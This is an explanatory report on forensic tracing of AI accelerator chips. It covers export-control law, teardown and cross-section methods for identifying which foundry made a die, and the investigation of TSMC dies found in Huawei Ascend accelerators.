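# Forensic tracing of AI chips: teardowns, serial numbers and smuggling cases

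## What there is to trace in an AI chip

Forensic tracing of AI chips establishes where an AI accelerator came from, who handled it along the way and where it ended up. An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910B, is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Laboratory engineers, export-control officers, prosecutors and company compliance staff all do some of this work, mainly because of US export controls. These have restricted whom foundries may supply since 2020 and where finished accelerators may go since 2022.

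Chips are easier to trace than the other things that go into an AI system. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that anyone can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a chip is a physical object and only a few firms can make an advanced one. Large-scale training also takes thousands of accelerators in one data centre, and their power draw is hard to hide. Power draw helps to locate clusters more than single chips, because an accelerator in a crate draws no power and the crate could hold any electronics, judging from the outside.

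### From design to data centre

Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators and pays other companies to make them. The design stage produces a circuit layout and a part number, which every copy of the chip will share. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea among its foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds the circuit on wafers of silicon. Each wafer yields many dies, and each die is a single piece of silicon that carries a circuit. The foundry uses a particular process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology such as "7 nm". Dimensions and materials differ from one foundry's node to another's and stay in the die permanently, so a laboratory can identify the factory years later. The foundry's order books also record the name of the customer who paid for the wafers, which is not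 in the die.

A bare die must be packaged before it can work as an accelerator. In packaging, the compute die goes onto a shared base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung and uses a packaging technology called CoWoS. One package can therefore hold silicon from two or three manufacturers, so there may be more than one correct answer to who made the chip.

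The H100 also gets an electronic identity during production. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a reference page from the security software company Edgeless Systems, the manufacturer burns a unique private key, which is a secret number, into tiny fuses in each chip. Nvidia then issues a certificate for the matching public key. The rack's switch trays, the networking units that connect accelerators, have electronic identities too. According to Nvidia's documentation, an issuing authority at the level of the manufacturing facility certifies each tray's identity.

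Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble and test the products. Packages go onto circuit boards, and the boards go into servers. Printed serial numbers appear at this stage, on labels that people can read without turning on the hardware.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three channels through which the hardware is then sold. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers themselves. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, often small, and scattered around the world.

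An export sale produces a purchase order, a commercial invoice, a statement of end use and, where the law requires one, an export licence. The exporter or its freight agent files the shipment's details in a US government database, the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number. These filings are open to export and customs officials but not to the public. The carrier adds an air waybill or bill of lading and its own tracking data. At the destination, a warehouse should log what arrived, and a data centre should have an inventory and a map showing which rack each machine is in.

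Together, such documents form a chain of custody, a record of who has held an item since it was made. In practice the chain is strongest near the factory and weakest near the end user, because each resale moves the next record into another company's files, often in another country. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the goods. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but proving a violation may require access to their books, which usually takes another government's help. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full trail of every chip is not feasible. They rate document checks low in effectiveness, partly because people can forge documents.

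### Identifying a model and identifying a unit

These stages leave behind identifiers that do quite different jobs.

| Identifier or record | Where it arises | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout, part number | Design | A model of chip |
| Dimensions and materials of the process node | Foundry | A manufacturing process, and so its owner |
| Secret key in the silicon | Chip production | One chip |
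| Serial number in firmware | Board or server assembly | One board or server |
| Serial number on a label | Board or server assembly | Whatever the label is stuck to |
| Invoice, export filing, waybill | Sale and shipment | One consignment |
| Inventory log, rack map | Data centre | The units present on a given date |

A chip's layout, process and part number identify its type. All H100s share them, so an examiner can't use them to tell one H100 from another. To trace a particular unit, an investigator needs a unique identifier.

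Identifiers of individual units differ in how hard they are to separate from the hardware. A label is the easiest to read but also the easiest to move. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. A label on a server's case also does not identify the accelerators inside, which can be removed. A serial number in firmware, the low-level software stored on the hardware, cannot be peeled off, but someone has to power up the machine and query it. The key in the silicon is the hardest to separate from the chip. It allows attestation, in which a chip proves its identity by producing a signature that only its own key could have made, but the chip must be running and its operator must be willing to connect it.

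An inspector who reads a serial number off a server in Malaysia learns little from it without a record of where that server was supposed to be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has data on quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald note that these figures add up past shipments and do not show what is in a building today. General record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but data centres in one pre-approved category, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year. An international chip registry, one of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues put forward for discussion, would be a more ambitious way to supply the missing records.

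### Three meanings of "origin"

Tracing a chip can mean finding out who manufactured the silicon, who sold and moved the unit, or where the unit is now. This report calls these the maker, the route and the location, because people easily confuse them and the evidence for each is different.

The analysis company TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor, reportedly an Ascend 910B. Observers had assumed that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made that chip. TechInsights identified the technology as TSMC's, although TSMC had not been allowed to make chips for Huawei since September 2020. heise online's *Surprise*, a news report on the finding, listed three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using up old stock, TSMC might still have been manufacturing for Huawei directly or through third parties, or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's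 technology more exactly than anyone expected. Only the third casts doubt on TSMC as the maker. In the first two, TSMC made the die, and examining it under a microscope cannot show how Huawei got it.

The foundry's name also does little to identify the buyer, since TSMC manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. The circuit layout narrows the possibilities considerably because a foundry can compare it with designs on file, but the customer that ordered the chips may not be the company that ends up with them. In October 2024, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted entity, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The report also acknowledges that TSMC's place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits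 of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From China* (2025) reported that the chips had reached Huawei through intermediaries.

TechInsights could not learn where other cards were by taking apart the one in its laboratory. Heise online passed on unofficial reports that Huawei had been selling such systems to large Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu since 2022, but the teardown could not have confirmed them.

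In Nvidia smuggling cases, by contrast, investigators are trying to establish the chips' route, their location, or both. Nobody disputes who designed an H100, and recognising one usually doesn't require a laboratory.

### Why the law cares

Each of these facts has consequences under US export law. Huawei has been on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements, since before the current AI boom. In August 2020 BIS tightened the restrictions with the *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule restricts Huawei from acquiring semiconductors produced abroad when they are the direct product of certain US software and technology. This covered chips made by TSMC, which states that it stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. The date of manufacture therefore matters as much as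 the maker. A TSMC die from 2019 inside a Huawei product may be lawful stock, while one from 2023 is evidence that somebody broke or evaded the rules.

Rules from January 2025 also require foundries to do more to vet their customers. TSMC may now need a licence to ship products made on 16-nanometre or finer processes to any destination unless specific conditions are met. BIS in effect presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre accelerators until the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise.

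The US began controlling exports of finished accelerators in 2022. In August, the government told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licences for export to China, and BIS released a general rule on October 7. BIS updated the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, the 2023 changes also covered the A800 and H800, and in April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to the H20. It granted some H20 licences in August 2025.

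The policy for China loosened again in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed that accounts for the size of the numbers, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

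The rule requires an independent US laboratory to confirm each shipment's technical capabilities before export, but the laboratory may test a representative sample of the batch. The test confirms that the goods are the type of chip named on the licence, but it does not by itself provide a way to recognise an individual H200 later.

Finding an Nvidia chip in China is therefore not enough to show that it was smuggled. An H800 may have arrived in the summer of 2023, before the October rule, and an H20 may have arrived under a licence. To judge whether a chip was smuggled, an investigator also needs to know its model, when it arrived and by what route.

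The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains, BIS now requires licences for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion to unauthorised destinations or users. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling. A chip can therefore become part of a violation when the remote customer changes, even if the chip stays in its authorised rack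 and its label and papers are in order.

### Persistent traces

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold and for what, and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on what evidence survives without anyone's cooperation.

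A persistent trace is evidence that remains after an activity and that a verifier can find without knowing in advance where to look. The uranium particles that nuclear inspectors collect by wiping surfaces inside a facility come close to this. Does an AI accelerator leave any comparable trace of where it was made, how it travelled or where it has run? Or does tracing work only once an investigator already has the chip, its paperwork or a suspect?

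## How a teardown identifies the factory that made a die

A laboratory identifies the foundry that made a die by measuring the die's smallest repeating structures and comparing them with those of chips from known foundries. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, distinguish this technology analysis from the system-level teardown, which lists a product's components, and from circuit extraction, which recovers the die's logic. A laboratory can identify the foundry without extracting the circuit, which saves a great deal of labour.

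### From purchase to cross-section

The laboratory first needs a sample, and preferably several. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023, was easy to get, and TechInsights announced its first findings on the processor within about a day. Data-centre accelerators are harder to get. Before opening anything, examiners should record where the product came from and photograph the markings on the package, because the next steps destroy the package.

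*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes how laboratories reach the silicon. Technicians use acid to dissolve the plastic that encloses most chips. An advanced package may hold several dies under a metal lid, which they mill off. In an AI accelerator, the examiner must then treat each die separately.

Once the die is exposed, the examiner can read any markings and photograph the whole surface. The photograph shows the die's size and its floorplan, the arrangement of processor cores, memory and other blocks.

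The transistors lie under many layers of metal wiring. Technicians strip the layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, and must keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below. After each step they photograph the surface in tiles with a scanning electron microscope, which resolves far smaller details than an optical one, and software stitches the tiles together. One layer can take up to 1,000 images, according to Hepp and colleagues.

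Recovering the circuit requires all of these steps, but a cross-section gives more information about the manufacturing process with less work. The laboratory destroys one die by cutting down through all its layers, often before delayering any other, because the cut exposes the thickness and material of each layer. The examiner can then measure the spacing of the structures edge-on under an electron microscope.

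*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives an unusually open account of such measurements. STEEL, the teardown laboratory of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, examined the Kirin 9030, a recent Huawei phone chip. The team cut slices in two perpendicular directions, one to show the transistors' fins and the other their gates. One slice, meant to show graphics logic, had a puzzling pattern of three fins and then five. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies chemical elements, showed that the cut had missed the logic and gone through a block of memory next to it. An examiner who compared that slice with another chip's logic would have mistaken a difference in circuit type for a difference in manufacturing process.

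### What differs between foundries at "7 nm"

A label such as "7 nm" is a commercial name and describes no particular dimension of the transistor, as the reference site WikiChip explains. Each foundry chooses dimensions to suit its own machines, and customers have to design within them. These are the dimensions that examiners mostly compare:

- Fin pitch is the distance between neighbouring fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current.
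- Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring gates, the strips that cross the fins and switch the current on and off.
- Metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in a given layer. Engineers number the layers upwards from M0.
- Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard blocks of logic.
- Memory-cell area is the area of the small circuit that stores one bit of on-chip memory.

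A die's materials can also help identify the factory. In its first 7 nm process, N7, TSMC replaced the tungsten in its transistor contacts with cobalt, and spectroscopy can tell the two metals apart.

Transistor density, the figure that news stories quote most, is a poor guide to who made a die. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) compares SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, N+1, with TSMC's processes. N+1 has the same gate pitch and M2 pitch as TSMC's older 10 nm process, and a larger fin pitch. Yet SMIC fitted 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, partly by making the cells short. WikiChip's figure for TSMC's dense N7 cells is 91.2 million. Because the two foundries reached nearly the same density with different dimensions, an examiner has to look at the combination of dimensions.

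Examiners also need reference samples. Alongside the Huawei chip, STEEL Team and colleagues took apart a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a refinement of N7. They measured its M2 pitch at about 43 nm instead of the expected 40 or so, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at that spot. They measured the fin pitch at 34 nm. They cite 33 nm as the usual figure for N7's dense cells, while WikiChip gives 30. When measurements and published references disagree by this much, a difference of 2 or 3 nm in one dimension isn't enough to tell which of two foundries made a chip.

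### A worked example: the Kirin 9000S

The Mate 60 Pro used the Kirin 9000S, a processor designed by Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon. Its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, was made on TSMC's 5 nm process, which Huawei could no longer use. TechInsights measured the new die at 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than the old one. The new die's features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than anything TechInsights had seen at 5 nm. Measurements of the gate pitch, fin pitch and lower metal pitches placed it in the 7 nm class. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC's second 7 nm-class process, N+2, citing "various identifying features on the die", but did not list those features in its public announcement.

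An outsider can check part of that reasoning against published figures. The table below compares WikiChip's dimensions for N7, which offers designers a dense and a fast type of cell, with figures for SMIC from STEEL Team and colleagues. They state the cell height of N+2 directly. The other N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage reductions they report for its successor, N+3. For example, they report that the gate pitch fell by 9.5% to 57 nm, so N+2's must have been 57 ÷ 0.905, or about 63 nm.

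| Dimension, in nm | TSMC N7, dense cells | TSMC N7, fast cells | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 | 64 | about 63 | 57 |
| Cell height | 240 | 300 | 252 | 228 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 40 | about 40 | 32.5 |
| M2 pitch | 40 | 40 | about 42 | 40 |

Metal pitches cannot distinguish N+2 from N7, because the M0 pitch is the same and the 2 nm difference at M2 is smaller than the measurement error on the Helio. N+2's gate pitch rules out TSMC's dense cells but is within a nanometre of that of TSMC's fast cells. Cell height distinguishes those two, because TSMC's fast cells are 300 nm tall and SMIC's N+2 cells are 252 nm. For N+3, the examiner would need to use the M0 pitch instead, because it differs most clearly from that of TSMC's dense cells, while the gate and M2 pitches are the same.

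On-chip memory supports the same conclusion. STEEL Team and colleagues describe N+2's memory cells as unusually large for the 7 nm class. The ratio of M1 wires to gates is less conclusive. It is 3:2 in N+2 and 1:1 in TSMC's N6, but TSMC also used 3:2 in N7+, a separate 7 nm variant.

This evidence is stronger for ruling out N7 than for showing that SMIC made the chip. The three N+2 chips that STEEL Team and colleagues list are all Huawei Kirins, and the 9000S is the earliest, so the N+2 column probably describes the 9000S itself. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* also treats it as the first commercial chip of its kind. In place of an earlier N+2 chip, TechInsights had a Bitcoin-mining chip that SMIC had made on the older N+1 process. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*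 reports many similarities between that chip and TSMC's 7 nm technology. SMIC is still the best reading, but attributing the first chip from a new process depends on its similarity to the manufacturer's older chips and on ruling out other manufacturers. Investigators can match a chip to a reference sample from the same process only once a second chip appears.

### Whose process and whose circuit

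TechInsights, as quoted by Wccftech, found that the Kirin 9020 in a later Huawei phone had the same minimum features, wiring stack and critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000S. This is a process match, meaning that the same manufacturing technology produced two different circuits. A design match is a likeness in the circuit itself, and two chips can have either kind of match without the other.

The Kirin 9000S and the Kirin 9000 share a designer and a family name, but they have different floorplans, processor cores and foundries. Their markings are misleadingly similar. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* notes that the "Hi36A0 GFCV120" on the SMIC die resembles the markings in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021, whose Kirin 9000 chips came from TSMC.

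When Huawei put a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9006C into a laptop, industry experts speculated that SMIC had made it, which would have been a second breakthrough within months (Taipei Times, 2024). TechInsights found that the chip had the same process and wiring stack as the Kirin 9000 and concluded with high confidence that TSMC had made it. Tom's Hardware describes the two dies as identical.

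A die's layout alone is unreliable evidence of which foundry made it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* discussed die photographs of the Ascend 910B in detail but still repeated the assumption that SMIC had made it.

Neither kind of match shows who ordered the wafers, because one company can order wafers of another's design and the silicon would be the same.

Teardowns may become less reliable for identifying the foundry that made a die. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. If Hua Hong reproduces them faithfully, a die that matches N+2 could have come from either company.

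### How closely an examiner can date a die

An examiner who finds a TSMC die in a Huawei product wants to know whether it was made before the cutoff of September 2020. Packages often carry a code for the year and week of packaging. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* dates the packaging of the Kirin 9006C to week 35 of 2020, which ended on 30 August, about two weeks before the cutoff. Production on the 5 nm process began in 2020, so if the code is genuine, TSMC made this 5 nm die in the first eight months of that year.

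The date code on the Kirin 9000S may not be reliable. Gizmochina (2023) reported that a tipster had spotted the code "2035" on the chip, meaning week 35 of 2020, and inferred that Huawei had "successfully pranked the whole world" with old TSMC stock. The chip's measured dimensions are too large for TSMC's 5 nm process, which rules this out, and its floorplan is also different. But 2020 is hard to accept as the date of an N+2 die, because SMIC's earlier N+1 process only came to outside attention in 2022. Whoever packages a chip prints the code, and an outsider cannot verify it without the packager's records.

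The process version shows only the earliest date a die could have been made. TSMC began mass production on N7 in April 2018 and on N7+ in the second quarter of 2019, but a die from either process could have been made much later. The dimensions of a TSMC 7 nm die therefore can't show whether it was made before or after September 2020, which is why old stock remained a possible explanation for the Ascend 910B.

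Neighbouring components can help narrow down when the finished product was assembled. In some Kirin 9030 packages, STEEL Team and colleagues found memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT with a packaging code for week 45 of 2025. The memory was joined to the processor after that, though the processor die could have been older.

### Testing for the plant without opening the chip

A foundry may run the same process in several plants, or fabs, whose chips are hard to tell apart by cross-section. Researchers working on "fab-of-origin attestation" try to distinguish them with electrical measurements, which leave the chip intact. Even when two plants follow the same recipe, their wires differ slightly in resistance and their transistors in speed. Because chips from different plants can have overlapping values, researchers measure many properties and combine them with a classifier, a program that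 learns from labelled examples.

In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues designed a chip at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to study how to identify a chip's manufacturer. It carried 512 test circuits, including resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators, which are loops whose speed depends on the transistors and wiring. Two anonymous fabs made the chip in a very old 350 nm technology. Fab A supplied 79 working chips from one batch, and Fab B supplied 80 from two batches.

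The best single measurement, on one type of capacitor, would have misclassified an estimated 3.8% of chips, while a measurement on one type of metal resistor would have misclassified 45.6%, little better than chance. Using all the circuits together, the classifier assigned 157 of the 159 chips (98.7%) to the right plant and misclassified one chip from each plant.

The same technique also told Fab B's two batches apart, with 79 of 80 correct in the best analysis. If batches from one plant are as easy to tell apart as chips from two plants, a classifier trained on a single batch from Fab A may have learned to recognise the batch rather than the plant. The team split the chips at random for training and testing, so no batch was new to the classifier. A convincing test would use a new batch from each plant. Helinski and colleagues concede that the result may be due to chance, because they had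 only three batches, and that identifying the plant that made a chip of unknown origin could be harder than choosing between two.

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016) came closer to commercial practice by using two large industrial datasets from a 65 nm Texas Instruments radio chip made at two plants. They built a classifier for the narrower task of deciding whether a chip came from the approved plant or somewhere else. They tailored it to one design because each design responds differently to a plant's quirks.

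An outside investigator would struggle to copy this method. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) notes that such methods depend on simulations or on test data from fabrication and packaging plants, and that most of those data are not public. It proposes identifying the origin of memory chips from a few of their statistical parameters, without registering each chip.

A related 2021 study, *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips*, tested the idea on 345 static memory chips from major manufacturers and identified the manufacturer with an F1 score of 93%. This score combines the share of a manufacturer's chips that the test finds with the share of its assignments to that manufacturer that are correct. The method produces one signature per manufacturer, so a buyer can use it to catch a chip labeled with the wrong manufacturer.

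Other counterfeits include lower-grade chips sold as higher-grade ones and parts salvaged from discarded equipment and sold as new. A salvaged chip will pass an origin test because it has the right maker. Detecting prior use requires evidence of ageing, so engineers have proposed "odometer" circuits that wear at a controlled rate.

Sandia National Laboratories followed up with patents in August 2018 and April 2019 on a ring-oscillator test circuit. Its *Test circuits for integrated circuit counterfeit detection* (2018) describes the circuit, which indicates the plant of origin and works independently of the main chip. Helinski and colleagues estimate that the oscillators take up less than 1% of a die 7 mm square. But the designer has to include them, and a designer with something to hide has no reason to do so.

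Odom (2025), in *Leveraging SRAM for Counterfeit Detection and Secure 3DIC Integration*, writes that counterfeit detection still largely relies on a known-good chip or some other external reference. None of these experiments involved an AI accelerator, and Helinski and colleagues were unsure whether their result would hold on newer processes. For a 7 nm accelerator of unknown origin, an investigator is better off with a cross-section.

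### How much weight a teardown can bear

Cutting a die destroys it, so a second laboratory has to find another unit or work from the first laboratory's images. Few laboratories could do either well. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars and say academic research is falling further behind modern chips. They also evaluated all 30 tools and datasets that accompanied the 187 papers and could reproduce key results with only seven. Most of that research concerns recovering circuits, which is harder than measuring a process, but the public still has little independent capacity to check a commercial finding.

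TechInsights sells the measurements behind such findings. Jones declined to print all of SMIC's pitches and referred readers to the paid report. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, noted that the free material on N+1 left out the M1 pitch, one of the key parameters. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced its initial analyses of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C and released them to early-access subscribers. People who read only the announcements have to take the attribution largely on trust.

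Agreement between competing laboratories offers some reassurance that an attribution is correct. In December 2025, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* attributed the chip to SMIC's N+3 process. Six months later SemiAnalysis, which advertises its laboratory as a rival to TechInsights, examined its own samples and named the same foundry and process. TechInsights describes N+3 as approaching the 5 nm class, while SemiAnalysis calls it a third-generation 7 nm process. Their agreement on the foundry matters more than either label, since "5 nm" and "7 nm" are loose terms.

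A teardown of one accelerator establishes who made the dies in that unit only, however many instruments the laboratory uses. When SemiAnalysis bought several phones of the same 16-gigabyte model, it found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory in others. If it had bought only one, it would have reported a single supplier. To establish who made the dies in every card with a given model number, an investigator needs more cards or the manufacturer's production records.

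## The Huawei Ascend case: from one opened chip to a supply route

When TechInsights took apart Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 card in 2024, it could tell that TSMC had made the processor die but not which company had ordered it. Within weeks, suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The teardown started the search, but connecting the die to a customer required TSMC's order records.

### The finding and the denials

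The public learned of the teardown through a leak in October 2024. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* relied on anonymous sources familiar with an unpublished TechInsights report, and TechInsights declined to comment. The sources said the firm had opened "at least one" accelerator, so the report may have been based on a single card.

The finding still mattered because observers had been crediting the Ascend 910B to SMIC, and each chip wrongly credited to SMIC made China's own manufacturing look stronger than it was. US officials had repeatedly doubted that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in large numbers.

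TSMC contacted the US Commerce Department about the teardown. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Reuters' *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*. In November 2024 the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were made at 7 nm or finer and could be used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List, which already included Huawei.

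All three companies denied wrongdoing. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. That statement covered only TSMC's own customers, so it could be true even if every one of Sophgo's dies ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the dies could still have reached Huawei through another company. Reuters tried to reach Sophgo in April 2025 but could not.

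Huawei's statement is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The company said that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US tightened its rules in 2020, and that it had never launched the 910B. Huawei held no launch event, and heise online noted that no official documentation for the chip existed, but customers could evidently buy it. The Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing the 910B in August 2023, and Bloomberg cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year.

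### The photographs that seemed to point to SMIC

Before the teardown, the best public evidence about the 910B was a set of die photographs from a chip enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts. Tom's Hardware compared the 910B's compute die with that of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made on its N7+ process. The older die measured 456 square millimetres and had 32 AI cores, while the newer one measured 666 square millimetres and seemed to have only 25, of a different type.

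Tom's Hardware took the larger die as a sign that SMIC's process packed transistors less densely than TSMC's, and thought it unlikely that Huawei had enlarged the cores enough to explain the difference. Dividing each die's area by its number of cores gives about 14 square millimetres per core for the 910 and 27 for the 910B. For the manufacturing process alone to account for that, SMIC's transistors would have to be packed little more than half as tightly as TSMC's. By Jones's figure, however, SMIC's N+1 process is almost as dense as TSMC's N7, and N7+ is not enough denser than N7 to account for the gap. The comparison is crude, since a die also holds memory interfaces and other blocks, but most of the growth probably came from the design. The die's size is therefore poor evidence of who made it, and Tom's Hardware cited no process measurements.

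SMIC may nevertheless have made the die in the photographs. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the STEEL laboratory, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that TSMC made Ascend dies for Huawei while SMIC was struggling to get its production going, and that Huawei's shipments contain dies from both foundries. If they are right, two cards with the same model name can contain dies from different foundries, and a teardown of one doesn't contradict a correct attribution of the other.

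An examiner could test this. Each foundry has its own fixed dimensions, so Huawei would have had to redo the physical design to move the chip from TSMC to SMIC. The two versions should therefore differ in cell height and probably in overall size. The test requires cross-sections of both dies, though, and TechInsights did not make its 910B report public.

### Old stock, an intermediary or a copy

Old stock was a reasonable guess among the three explanations that the teardown left open. Huawei reportedly stockpiled billions of euros' worth of chips in 2020, the TSMC processor in its Qingyun laptop dated from then, and the original Ascend 910 was already in production in 2019. But Huawei could not have just put leftover 910 dies into a renamed product, because die photographs show that the 910B has a different die. If the dies were old stock, Huawei must have finished the new design, had TSMC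 manufacture it in quantity before the cutoff, and held the dies until servers containing them appeared in 2022. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the ban.

A copy by SMIC was less likely from the start, because TechInsights had already examined SMIC's 7 nm-class chips and could tell them from TSMC's. A defender of the idea could still argue that SMIC had since improved its imitation, and outsiders had no published measurements to test that claim.

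Heise online also doubted that an intermediary was involved. It argued that a foundry sees the layout of whatever it manufactures, so no front company could order chips without TSMC realising what it was making. TSMC might fail to connect the 910B with Huawei only if the chip were an extensive new development that did not resemble the 910. Judging by the photographs, the 910B was such a chip, since its die was 46% larger and had fewer cores, which were of a new type. An engineer at TSMC could therefore have recognised it as a large AI chip but not as Huawei's.

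TSMC could also search its layout files for the circuit in the Huawei card. Reuters' sources said that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. The match was in the design, not just the manufacturing process, and two companies do not independently design the same AI processor.

The match also distinguishes between the three explanations. If Huawei had been using old stock, the matching order should have been its own, from 2020 or earlier. If SMIC had copied TSMC's process, TSMC would have no reason to keep the circuit on file under a recent customer. An order from Sophgo fits the use of an intermediary. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, to BIS and dates Huawei's purchases through Sophgo to 2023 and 2024.

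This account has gaps. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and TSMC acknowledges in its annual report only that one type of chip might have reached a restricted entity. A matching order shows that TSMC made the design for Sophgo, but not that the die TechInsights examined came from that order, although that is by far the most likely source. It also doesn't show who carried the dies from Sophgo to Huawei, or what Sophgo's managers knew. In his letter, Moolenaar calls Sophgo a "front company" for Huawei, which goes further than the public evidence. Placement on the Entity List is an administrative decision by the US government, not a court verdict.

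### The Ascend 910C

The 910C, the 910B's successor, combines two compute dies in one package. In October 2025, two months after announcing its first analyses of the chip, TechInsights said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This was better evidence than the public had a year earlier, because TechInsights stated the finding publicly and had opened more than one unit.

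This does not show that TSMC made the dies in every 910C. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies and TechInsights had opened three units at random, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three had TSMC dies. The units it opened were probably not a random sample, since chips bought at around the same time, or from the same seller, may well come from one production batch.

The samples also contained HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung had made it in one sample and SK Hynix in another. It is not unusual for a single model to have more than one memory supplier. For an investigator, it matters more that the memory and the compute dies have different legal histories.

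BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between those dates. A Samsung stack in a 910C may therefore have been exported lawfully, whereas a TSMC die made for Huawei in 2023 would have needed a licence. SemiAnalysis also alleges that some memory, attached to other chips, reached China after the deadline. An examiner who identified Samsung as a stack's maker could not tell from that alone whether the stack had left South Korea before or after the controls.

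### When TSMC made the dies

Accounts conflict on when TSMC made the dies. If Huawei's denial is true, TSMC made them by September 2020. Moolenaar's letter implies that TSMC made them in 2023 and 2024. A TSMC die in a product that TechInsights received in 2025 could suggest that TSMC was still making them after the scandal broke.

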